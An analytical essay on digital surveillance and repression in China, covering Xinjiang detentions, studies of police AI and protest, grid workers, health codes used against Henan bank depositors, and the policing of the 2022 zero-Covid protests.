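Officials in Xinjiang chose detainees by name, but often because of their family, age or religion. OHCHR describes a leaked list from Karakax county that gives the reasons for sending 311 people to the camps, including having too many children, being born in certain years, wearing a veil, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. Few of these reasons have anything to do with opposing the government, so in practice the system was closer to indiscriminate repression than to selective repression. Xinjiang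 also doesn't fit Steinert's expectation, from his work on the Stasi, that a regime determined to miss no opponent will imprison fewer people as its information improves. Its police collected more data than the Stasi could and detained far more people.

### Why the government turned to prevention

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici, in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), asked why the government changed its strategy in early 2017. The usual explanations are unrest in Xinjiang, a harder national line on ethnic minorities, and the arrival in 2016 of a new regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet. They add a foreign cause, the contact some Uyghurs made with armed Islamist groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East between 2014 and 2016. The contact was limited, but Greitens and her colleagues argue that it convinced party leaders that terrorism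 could spread into China from abroad and that many ordinary Uyghurs were vulnerable to its influence. Re-education was supposed to work rather like a vaccine, reaching people before they were radicalized.

The idea that radicalization is a disease almost anyone might catch is close to the government's own account. Newlines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* explains that Beijing says it detects early signs of radicalization and educates people before they commit attacks. The idea also helps to explain why the police accept so many false positives, since a policy based on it would deliberately detain people who have done nothing.

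The platform's monitoring of passports, foreign messaging apps and relatives abroad fits the argument well, but its monitoring of large families doesn't, and neither do other policies of the same period. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019, from 15.88 to 8.14 per thousand people. In 2018 doctors there performed 243 sterilizations for every 100,000 residents, compared with 32 in China as a whole.

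*Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a critique of the article by Greitens, Lee and Yazici, argues that the name given to these policies determines which facts seem important. Someone who sees them as counterterrorism will look at Syria, while someone who sees them as the destruction of a people will look at the birth rate. Human Rights Watch leans towards the second view, at least about the platform, and doubts that countering genuine terrorism was one of the platform's central goals. Fear of foreign militants may well explain the timing of the policies, but it does less to explain how far they went.

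### Violence and protest before and after 2017

There was serious violence in Xinjiang before the camps. Riots broke out in Ürümqi, the regional capital, in July 2009, and attackers bombed a market there in 2014. Attacks in other Chinese cities, which the government also called terrorism, killed scores of people. The government says terrorists and separatists carried out thousands of attacks in Xinjiang from 1990 through 2016, and that there have been no terrorist incidents since.

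Outsiders can't check either claim, because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region. Human Rights Watch notes that some of the earlier incidents may have arisen from local or even personal grievances. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2017* mentions accusations that officials had passed off arbitrary killings as clashes with terrorists. The official figures may therefore overstate violence before 2017 and understate it afterwards. Violence probably still fell, since repeated attacks as large as the market bombing would be hard to hide for so many years.

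Little open protest is visible either. After an ethnic Kazakh imam died in custody in June 2017, police detained more than 100 people for posting about the case online. In November 2022, crowds in Ürümqi protested against the city's Covid lockdown after a deadly fire. But the Associated Press reported that most of the people in videos of the protests were Han Chinese, and a Uyghur resident said Uyghurs were too frightened to join.

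The software probably accounts for only a small part of any fall in violence. If the last terrorist incident was in 2016, as the government says, the attacks had stopped before officials began sending large numbers of people to the camps in April 2017 and before the weekly lists of June. By then the authorities had been running a "Strike Hard" campaign for about three years, had confiscated many Uyghurs' passports, and had sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home.

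From 2017 the authorities did so much at once that researchers can't isolate the effect of the platform. In a leaked speech of June 2018, China's minister of public security said Xinjiang had 7,629 small street-corner police stations. By the government's count, 1.1 million officials had "paired up" with 1.6 million local people, whom they visited and often stayed with. In some counties and townships, an estimated 10% to 20% of minority adults were detained at some point in 2017 and 2018. Detaining that many people would disrupt almost any movement, however the police chose them. The platform also covered the whole region, so there is no similar area without it for comparison.

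Without the software, officials would have struggled to produce 24,412 names in a week or to stop particular people at checkpoints while letting others travel to work. The software also let senior officials monitor their subordinates, because the app recorded officers' locations when they filed reports. But the visits still took a huge amount of work, and Human Rights Watch questioned how long the authorities could sustain them.

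The government says everyone in the camps had "graduated" by the end of 2019. OHCHR could not confirm this, and the laws that allowed the camps were still in force in 2022. Many people are in ordinary prisons instead. In 2017 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more, about ten times as many as the year before. The figures don't separate political cases from ordinary crime. Anyone serving a full ten-year sentence that began in 2017 would still be in prison at the end of 2026.

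### Uyghurs abroad

Some Uyghurs outside China took up arms, mainly in Syria. In 2017 the Syrian government put their number at up to 5,000, though it had an interest in portraying its opponents as foreign jihadists. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Syria's new government planned to take about 3,500 foreign fighters, mostly Uyghurs, into its army. Most of the Uyghur fighters had presumably left China before the camps opened, so their presence in Syria is poor evidence that the camps drove people to fight.

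The evidence of backlash is better for peaceful campaigning. Relatives abroad and their supporters built public databases of people who had disappeared in Xinjiang, and they would have had little reason to do so without the mass detentions. In April 2021 the Chinese government responded to 10,708 entries from three of these databases, saying that almost a third were about convicted criminals serving sentences.

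The state made such work dangerous for families at home. A woman abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said that police questioned her mother about her phone number and frightened her. Her mother then used her son's identity card to buy a new SIM card and called Aylin. Two days later the police detained the mother and son. The platform also searched for Uyghurs who might come back. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), under the heading "backflow prevention", lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign citizenship and applied for Chinese visas, 344 of them in Turkey.

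This pursuit continued in February 2025, when Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years. That month OpenAI banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. Hussain (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that the users also had ChatGPT analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. They also drafted sales material saying the tool could send its findings to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests abroad. The sales material is weak evidence that the tool worked or that anyone used it.

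## Cameras, facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

In Xinjiang the authorities did so many things at once that researchers can't tell what the software contributed. Elsewhere in China, local governments bought cameras and facial recognition at different times and in different amounts, and many of their purchases are on public record. ChinaFile, an online magazine, examined records from Xiqiao, a small district of a fairly ordinary city. Officials there bought surveillance equipment at least six times between 2006 and 2019. They planned to install at least 1,400 cameras, including 300 with facial recognition in a single year. In one planning document, they promised a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people".

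Some of the products on sale have little use except against protests. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes one such product, an alarm made for police and other city authorities. Some cities bought far more of this equipment than others, so researchers can check whether those cities then had fewer protests.

### Police AI and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two large sets of records. The first contains 9,267 events of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. Judging by the paper's averages, only about a quarter of these events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

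The second is the finance ministry's database of government purchases, with 2,997,105 contracts from 2013 to 2019. Beraja and colleagues searched it for contracts with the 7,837 Chinese firms they had identified as makers of facial-recognition AI. Police forces and other public security agencies were the buyers in 28,023 of these contracts. In one from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

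Police buy more AI where there has been unrest, so comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it) was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter and also bought more cameras.

Beraja and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the weather, which the police don't control. They started with 18 measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, and used LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables that add little, to find the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted unrest mainly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people then had a reason to protest and needed only a good opportunity. From these combinations they calculated how much unrest the weather should have produced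 in each prefecture and quarter. They call weather that favours unrest "conducive".

They then asked whether the same conducive weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, the calculation is:

**unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors**

AI is measured by the contracts the police had accumulated up to the previous quarter, and all variables are in standard deviations from their averages. The important number is c, which is negative if AI weakens the effect of the weather.

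The baseline estimate of b is 0.918 and that of c is −0.227. Weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest than usual raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average. AI and high-resolution cameras, measured together, cut the effect of the weather by more than half, while cameras on their own had no detectable effect.

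| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of the weather (c) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI, baseline | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Police AI, controlling for population | −0.273 | 0.131 |
| Police AI and cameras combined | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 |

The baseline result is fragile. The estimate is about 1.96 times its standard error, almost exactly the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Beraja and colleagues mark it as significant only at the looser 10% level. It passes the 5% test when they control for population, and so does the combined result for AI and cameras.

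A bigger worry is that police AI, unlike the weather, is not random. Prefectures with a lot of it differ from others in many ways, and one of those differences might make their residents less responsive to the weather. The last two rows of the table are placebo tests of this. If cities were calmer because their governments were well run or technologically advanced, AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks should have had the same effect as police AI. Its effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Past unrest also did not change how people responded to the weather.

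These tests help but are not conclusive. The estimates for police AI and for other AI are imprecise enough that the two effects could be the same size. The main controls also allow for rich or populous prefectures having more unrest in a given quarter, but not for their reacting differently to the weather. Beraja and colleagues did allow for this in the case of police hiring, and the result barely changed.

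Censorship could produce the same pattern. If censors hid a quarter of all events in prefectures with a lot of police AI, recorded unrest there would respond a quarter less to the weather, even if the AI had no effect. Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, though the same officials may well decide how much to spend on AI and how hard to censor.

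Even if the result is right, it concerns surges of unrest more than its usual level. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer events a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4 per prefecture. The figure shrinks after controlling for population. Prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had *more* unrest in average weather, and had less only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more conducive to unrest than usual (0.246 ÷ 0.569). This is probably because police buy more of this equipment where unrest is already common, a problem the study used weather to address. The study therefore supports the claim that police AI dampens unrest when conditions favour it, but doesn't show how much unrest AI prevents over a year.

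The article's title refers to a loop that Beraja and colleagues think could entrench the government. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help the firms that sell it to improve it, and the better software may then make the next round of unrest easier to suppress. Within two years of winning a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. However, Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that "China's political stability is primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)".

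### Where the cameras are

Purchase records show how many cameras a city bought but not where it put them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, used image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images taken at 577,637 locations. It linked the resulting map to 136,330 protests with known locations and to records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

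Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots. Protests appeared to increase between 200 and 400 metres away, and there was no effect beyond that. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests.

These findings are consistent with each other if cameras move protests to the next block instead of preventing them. That might still help the government, since officials can more easily ignore a crowd a block away.

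Cities with more facial recognition, by contrast, had considerably fewer protests overall, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. The authors suggest that a visible camera makes people careful only while they are in front of it, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify them, so officers can go to the organizers before a protest grows. In the deterrence formula, a camera hardly raises the chance of punishment (q1) if nobody connects its footage to a name.

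This agrees well with Beraja and colleagues, who used different protest data and also found that cameras mattered only in combination with AI. But both studies measure facial recognition through purchase records, which don't show whether the systems worked or whether officers used them. Cities also choose whether to buy, so the association probably understates the effect if they buy after unrest, as Beraja and colleagues found, but overstates it if the cities that buy are also better at removing reports of protests. The abstract doesn't give the size of the fall in protests, so it is hard to judge how much either error matters.

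The finding about cameras also depends on how well the software detects them. In *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021), an earlier project that mapped cameras in American cities, a typical camera took up 30 to 50 pixels of an image with more than 400,000, and people had to check what the software found. If the Chinese map misses many cameras, some places recorded as unwatched are in fact watched, and the effect of cameras will seem smaller than it is. Missed cameras could therefore hide a modest city-wide effect, but they are less likely to produce a false effect that stops at 200 metres.

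People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that this effect fades as they learn how risky disobedience really is. They tested this with two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. They studied everyday compliance, so the same may not be true of protest, which is riskier. If it is, a study of newly installed cameras would overstate their lasting effect.

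### The people who act on the data

Knowing that someone is planning a protest is of little use to the authorities unless somebody visits that person. In Chinese cities, the visitor is often a *grid worker*, a neighbourhood-level agent who monitors households, settles disputes and reports risks. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, describes agents like these from fieldwork in Shaanxi province. They patrol in red armbands or vests, record who moves in and out, and regularly visit people the authorities consider a threat to stability, including former prisoners and anyone who has taken part in a protest.

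The agents are not formal government employees, and their pay depends on a points system. In many neighbourhoods, each agent starts the month with ten points. An agent loses one point for failing to visit a listed person or record a patrol, and two to five points for failing to settle a complaint before it turns into collective action.

Guo found that agents and cameras both reduced the number of protests, but only agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. This is probably because an agent can respond to the complaint. A grid worker who knows a family can promise that someone will look into their unpaid compensation, or warn them what will happen to their son's job if they go to the provincial capital. The promise reduces the grievance and the warning makes acting on it riskier, and a camera can do neither. The Stasi also knew a great deal about people's complaints, but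 its informers worked in secret and couldn't offer to fix anything.

Guo's finding that cameras reduce protest seems to conflict with the two studies above. The essay doesn't give the size of the effects or explain how Guo accounted for governments placing both agents and cameras where they expect trouble. Guo may also have counted cameras connected to facial recognition. Whichever study is right about cameras, it is plausible that agents handle escalation better.

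Superiors can't see what their agents do. A grid worker who loses points when a complaint escalates has a reason to hide complaints, and one who dislikes confronting angry neighbours can stay at home and report a patrol that never happened. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The police app in Xinjiang recorded officers' locations partly to check on them, and many other governments in China now do something similar.

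Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied this monitoring using 51,611 government contracts, some for watching citizens and others for watching the state's own workers. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, from the Population Studies and Training Center, summarizes the results. Grid workers have to carry smartphones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Some cities add body cameras or AI systems that check the reports. The frequency of protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced such monitoring. Zhang argues that watching citizens and watching workers can each reduce protest alone, and may also reinforce each other.

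The summary doesn't include the size of the fall. A city that starts tracking its grid workers is probably taking protest more seriously in general, and it may also hire more of them or censor more. Workers can also satisfy location tracking without doing the job well, because it records where they walked but not whether they spoke to anyone or reported honestly what they heard. Still, if Zhang is right, some of the effect that other studies credit to facial recognition may come from better supervision of grid workers, since cities that buy one system may well buy the other.

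The technology has changed who does this work more than it has reduced the need for workers. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and that more of their new recruits had desk jobs. Yet even in Shenzhen, one of China's main technology centres, grid management remains labour-intensive and depends on insecure jobs, according to CASSIS's *Exploring Shenzhen’s state gig economy* (2026). A government can apparently replace some patrol officers with software and still rely on many badly paid workers to visit people's homes.

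### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Grid workers deal with complaints one at a time, but a government can also try to keep the whole population content through pensions, hospitals and farm subsidies. Xu found that counties relied less on such benefits and more on arrests once they had the Golden Shield, the police surveillance system.

The system let police stop a particular person without needing facial recognition. It combined a database of local residents with a list of people for "high-priority monitoring", and connected both to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone on the list who wanted to petition the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

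After completing the first phase, which ended in 2005, counties spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew, but more slowly than in other counties. The shortfall in welfare and agricultural spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so Xu concludes that governments did more than move a fixed sum from one budget to the other; they seem to have decided that they had less need to win public goodwill.

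The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, which completed their systems in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu measured repression with a database of political prisoners, most of them detained for what they had said, published or organized. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year, an increase of roughly three-quarters on the average of 0.13 for all counties.

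The increase is small in absolute terms, at about 60 extra prisoners a year across all 660 counties, in a country with thousands of protests. These imprisonments could still have prevented many protests if others would have followed the people imprisoned. In the threshold model, removing one early joiner can keep everyone else at home. The database also leaves out milder measures, such as blocked journeys and warnings at people's homes, which are probably much more common than prison.

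By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the pilot counties may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide from the system. Another possibility is that the other counties had caught up, since the pilots were meant to show them what to buy. These explanations have very different implications for opposition, and the prisoner data are consistent with all three.

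Xu's results also suggest that surveillance could increase discontent even if no one is angry about the surveillance itself. If it leads local governments to spend less on keeping residents satisfied, residents will have more reason to protest. This is an inference from the spending figures.

### What counts of protest can show

China stopped publishing regular figures on unrest long ago, so the best current counts come from outside the country. Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, has collected reports of protest since June 2022 from news media, civil society groups and Chinese social media, using machine learning to help find them. The table combines figures from Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* and *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) with figures from *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the monitor's latest issue.

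| Period | Events | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | not given |
| 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

By the end of September 2026 the total was 16,845. The sharp drop in the 2026 figures probably reflects censorship rather than a collapse in protest. On 12 February the Chinese internet regulator ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had about 50% fewer posts about protests from March to June than in the year before the order.

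A drop of that size could account for the whole decline. The figure for April to June implies about 1,540 events in the same months of 2025. If the number of protests had stayed the same and Freedom House had found only half as many, it would have counted about 770. It counted 846. This check is rough, because Freedom House has other sources and one protest can produce many posts. It is also partly circular, since fewer protests would lead to fewer posts even without censorship. But the posts fell soon after the order, and nothing else obvious happened then that would have halved the number of protests.

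Some of the 44% rise in 2025 may be a recovery in reporting. Freedom House documented another censorship campaign at the start of 2024, which also seems to have reduced the number of reports for a long time.

Even perfect counts of protests would be weak evidence of the effect of surveillance, because so much else changes from year to year. China's property crisis has left developers unable to finish flats or pay builders. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of the recorded protests and homeowners 27%, and construction sites accounted for more than half of the workers' protests. Protests over land seizures and forced moves were about five times as common in 2025 as in 2023, according to 吳. The total number of protests could have risen during those years even if surveillance prevented many of them.

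The counts show that cameras and facial recognition have not made protest rare. The news reports used by Beraja and colleagues covered events from 2014 to 2020, including threats and demands as well as protests. Freedom House recorded more than half as many events in 2025 alone. Chinese citizens evidently still gather in public to demand unpaid wages, even though they know the police can identify them.

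These protests may not amount to organized opposition. Most target a building company, a property manager or a local official, and the participants want money or a finished flat. People who expect the government to settle such disputes may not see themselves as opposing it, and officials may not punish them as opponents. By contrast, most of the prisoners in Xu's data had been detained for speech and association. Surveillance could therefore be very effective at stopping people from connecting local complaints into a national movement while leaving thousands of those complaints in place. Freedom House's totals would be much the same whether or not surveillance had this effect.

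The police also have almost nobody to arrest before some protests, because people gather without weeks of planning that facial recognition or a grid worker might discover. Since 2024 Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases in which a death or other personal tragedy brought hundreds of people onto the streets, usually because they thought local officials had responded badly. In June 2026, cruelty to an animal set off a large protest in Chongqing. The protests of November 2022 began in a similar way, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, but they spread to many other cities.

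## Health codes and the protests against China's zero-Covid policy

The crowds that gathered across China in November 2022 wanted an end to zero-Covid, the government's policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Officials had enforced the policy for almost three years with the help of the health code, a phone app that rated each person's risk of infection. A bad rating could keep someone out of shops, off trains or inside their home. More than 900 million people had used the app by the end of 2021, so it reached far beyond the dissidents and minorities whom the police usually watched.

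### How the health code worked

The technology company Alibaba built a health code for its home city, Hangzhou, in about four days in February 2020, and all 31 provincial governments had codes of their own within 39 days (Zhang 2022, *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps*). The codes ran inside WeChat and Alipay, two apps that most people already had.

Users entered their name, national identity number, recent travel and any symptoms. The system combined this with other data, which in Hangzhou included phone locations from the three national mobile operators, a national database of close contacts, and a database of "key populations" that the published specifications did not define. A developer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that’s become part of life in China* said the data came mainly from local police departments and showed when and where a person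 had passed a mobile phone mast.

Each city or province set its own rules, but they were broadly similar:

| Colour | Who received it | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone without a yellow or red code | Free movement |
| Yellow | People from risky areas or with possible exposure; in Shanghai, also those who missed a required test | About a week of quarantine, no entry to public places |
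| Red | Infected people, their contacts and their contacts' contacts | About two weeks of isolation, or treatment |

Some rules were bound to flag many healthy people. According to GoChengdu's *Why Your Health Code Might Now Turn Yellow?*, a code in Chengdu was likely to turn yellow if the person's phone had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-metre-wide area as a confirmed case. An area that size, about half a square kilometre, could hold 10,000 people in a dense district. In March 2022 officials in Fujian province said they had assigned red and yellow codes before checking who had been in a risky area, because the omicron variant spread so fast. The local reporter Zhang Hongpeng wrote that they had increased the hotline staff to 200 to deal with the results.

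People could appeal their code's colour through a hotline, the app or their neighbourhood workers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) told residents to submit proof, such as a hospital discharge certificate, and said the app would show the reason for the colour. Elsewhere, people had to take a test, account for their movements over the past fortnight or finish isolating at home. Shen and Wang (2023), in *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics*, write that the vast majority of citizens did not know the detailed rules for changing a code, and call for a law letting people seek redress in court.

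It was also hard to prove a code wrong. Cong (2021), in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, notes that the program estimated how likely someone was to have met an infected person, not whether they had. Staying healthy therefore did not show that a red code was a mistake. An official who wanted to confine someone for other reasons could use that uncertainty to conceal the motive.

### Red codes for bank depositors

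In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from across China travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to complain to the banking regulator, and some planned to gather there on 13 June. Depositors' health codes turned red when they arrived in the city or scanned a Zhengzhou venue code from home.

The depositors soon had good evidence that their codes had not changed because of the virus. Fortune (2022) reported that Henan had no official risk areas at the time. Two depositors who had travelled with relatives told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that their own codes had changed but their relatives' had not. A man named Deng was in a depositors' chat group where somebody had shared the code for an exit of Zhengzhou's railway station. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that his health code turned red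 when he scanned the station code.

Depositors complained online and to journalists, and national media covered the story. Many of the codes turned green again on 14 June. The city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June and announced the results on 22 June. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had reached Henan and 871 were elsewhere.

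The inspectors blamed two people in the city's epidemic command centre for the decision. Feng Xianbin, also a senior official on the Party commission for political and legal affairs, lost his Party and government posts. His deputy, Zhang Linlin, received a serious warning and a demotion. The three people who carried out the order, including a manager at the company that handled the city's data, received demerits. These were internal disciplinary measures. A lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* said any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. In July, Sixth Tone found that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

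Henan officials used the health codes for preventive repression. This required no cells and few officers, because guards at stations and shops all over the city were already turning away anyone with a red code. The officials identified people with money in the banks accurately, but identified those who meant to protest much less accurately, since a depositor's health code could turn red after they scanned a code out of curiosity. The tactic also turned a local banking dispute into national news about the health code.

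Other people suspected the same treatment. A homebuyer who had complained to the authorities found her code was red, but neighbourhood staff told her they could not process an appeal because the code was green in their system. Her code changed back the day she reported the problem to the provincial health commission, according to Global Times. That August, Minquan, a Henan county of 700,000 people, put its whole population under "health code-based management", then backed down after online criticism (Sixth Tone, *Mass Red, Yellow Health Codes Confuse Henan County Residents*, 2022).

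### From a bridge in Beijing to dozens of campuses

In October 2022, just before the Party congress that gave Xi Jinping a third term, a lone protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge. One called Xi a traitor and demanded his removal. Few protests followed immediately. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023) recorded a dip in protests of all kinds around the congress, which could reflect tighter security or heavier censorship.

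On 24 November a deadly fire broke out in Ürümqi, where many people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Residents protested there, and on 26 November a crowd gathered on a Shanghai street named after the city. By the next day people were demonstrating across Beijing, including at Peking and Tsinghua universities. ChinaFile's *China in Protest* describes students holding up blank sheets of paper to represent everything they were forbidden to say. The White Paper protests were named after these sheets, although Chuang's *Beyond the White Paper* (2023) says the sheets were barely visible in Shanghai.

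The available counts measure different things. Statista's *Protests Against Zero-Covid Policy in China* gives the analyst Nathan Ruser's count of public protests over one weekend and the following Monday. Times Higher Education's *Demonstrations on scores of campuses in China Covid protests* (2022) counted affected institutions, and Freedom House counted individual acts of dissent over six months.

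| Period in 2022 | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September and October | 48 acts of dissent against Covid rules | Freedom House |
| November | 89 acts of dissent against Covid rules | Freedom House |
| Late November | 73 protests in the nationwide movement | Freedom House |
| 26 to 28 November | 43 protests in 22 cities | Ruser |
| Up to 28 November | 79 universities and colleges | Times Higher Education |

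Thousands of people took part. Freedom House found that the most common slogan was "end the lockdown". Some protesters also demanded free expression, and a few called for Xi or the Party to step down, which made these protests much more political than the usual disputes over wages and unfinished flats.

### How police traced the protesters

Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes how police identified one protester by his phone and another by his face. The first, a man in his twenties, wore a balaclava and goggles to the Beijing protest, and hid in bushes and changed his jacket when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. The police phoned him the next day because they had detected his phone in the area, and twenty minutes later three officers were at his door. The article explains that small boxes in Chinese cities imitate mobile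 phone masts and record every phone that connects to them. The second protester had taken off his medical mask for a moment. An officer told him by phone that facial recognition had identified him and that there would be no second chance.

Police also used informants and searched phones. *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022) cites several people who said officers in Shanghai and other large cities were checking phones at random.

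The health code may also have helped the police, but the evidence is thin. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who took more than 20 calls from protesters and from friends and relatives of people in detention, told the news agency AFP that Beijing police might have used codes that taxi passengers had scanned on their way to the protests. In the report, carried by Channels Television (2022), she said she did not know exactly how the police had done it. Many of her callers from Beijing said they had only walked past the protests.

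Phone tracking produces false positives of this kind because it shows who was nearby but not what they were doing. The police limited the consequences of these mistakes by starting with a call or visit, which usually ended with a warning and a promise not to protest again. They could frighten hundreds of people this way and save detention for those they considered organizers or especially outspoken. In the deterrence formula, a passer-by and an organizer might be equally likely to hear from the police, but the organizer would face a much larger punishment.

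Most of the detentions Wang heard about lasted less than 24 hours, but longer ones followed after the protests ended. On 30 November, Beijing police held Cao Zhixin, an editor, and five friends for a day because they had mourned the victims of the fire. Cao was later among those arrested in a secret crackdown that began in December. According to Global Voices, the crackdown attracted public attention only in mid-January, when a video Cao had recorded before her arrest came out. In it, she asked the world not to let the protesters disappear.

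Nobody has published a reliable total of the protesters detained. Hong Kong Free Press' *Dozens of Covid protesters still behind bars in China, NGO says* (2023) reported that dozens were still in custody in late January. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) reported that authorities were also harassing protesters' lawyers and friends.

### Why the government gave up zero-Covid

On 7 December, ten days after the weekend of protests, the government announced ten measures that dismantled most of the policy. People no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel between cities. A separate app that recorded which cities people had visited shut down on 13 December. Infections, hospital admissions and deaths then rose sharply.

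The timing is the best evidence that the protests mattered. Freedom House also found that the authorities made concessions more often after protests against lockdowns than after other protests.

But the government had other reasons to change course. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) say in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it acted amid growing economic and administrative strain. Lockdowns kept people from working, and local governments had to staff testing sites, checkpoints and hotlines. These strains had been building for months, so they explain why the leadership might have wanted to end the policy, but not why it did so that week.

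The virus may have forced the decision. Officials justified the change by saying the latest variant had weakened. That was a convenient explanation for a government that did not want to be seen yielding to protesters, but faster spread was a real problem, as the rushed codes in Fujian had shown months earlier. If infections were already out of control by late November, the government would soon have had to abandon the policy whether or not anyone protested. The wave of infections that followed does not show whether they were, because lifting the restrictions would have caused one anyway.

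Most likely, costs and the spread of the virus had made zero-Covid very hard to sustain, and the protests brought its end forward by weeks or months. This inference rests mainly on the order of events, because the leadership has not published its deliberations.

### The effect of surveillance on the movement

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance helped to provoke the protests because anger built up over arbitrary codes and failed appeals. The Henan case shows that the code could cause outrage. But protesters mostly demanded an end to lockdowns, which a government can enforce with fences and guards rather than codes. China had introduced the code in 2020 to replace blanket restrictions with more precise ones, and it was popular at first. In a July 2020 poll by the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, respondents gave it an average of 8.49 out of 10. They may not have been fully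 honest with a Party newspaper, and two more years of restrictions could have changed their minds.

Lockdowns were also meant to stop a virus rather than to punish opponents, so anger at them is not quite backlash against repression. The health code probably contributed to the protests indirectly, by making it practical to sustain a hated policy for so long. No study has compared cities with stricter and looser codes, the obvious way to test whether the code also contributed directly.

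Surveillance failed to prevent the protests. Like other protests set off by a tragedy, they needed little planning, because the fire gave people in many cities the same reason to go out on the same weekend. In the threshold model, news of a crowd in Shanghai could bring out students in Beijing who had never discussed a protest with anyone. Surveillance may still have kept the crowds small. Freedom House's minimum estimate is 23,000 participants across all the protests it recorded between June and early December, on every subject, in a country of 1.4 billion. Censorship and fear of identification could each explain part of the low turnout, but the counts don't measure how many people stayed home out of fear.

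There is better evidence that surveillance helped stop the protests from becoming a lasting organization. People contacted by the police deleted Telegram, which they had used to coordinate, and stopped using other foreign apps and software for bypassing China's internet controls. This cut them off from one another just when they might have formed a network with the people they had met that weekend. The man who had worn the balaclava said that he was terrified and that it would be very difficult to mobilize people again.

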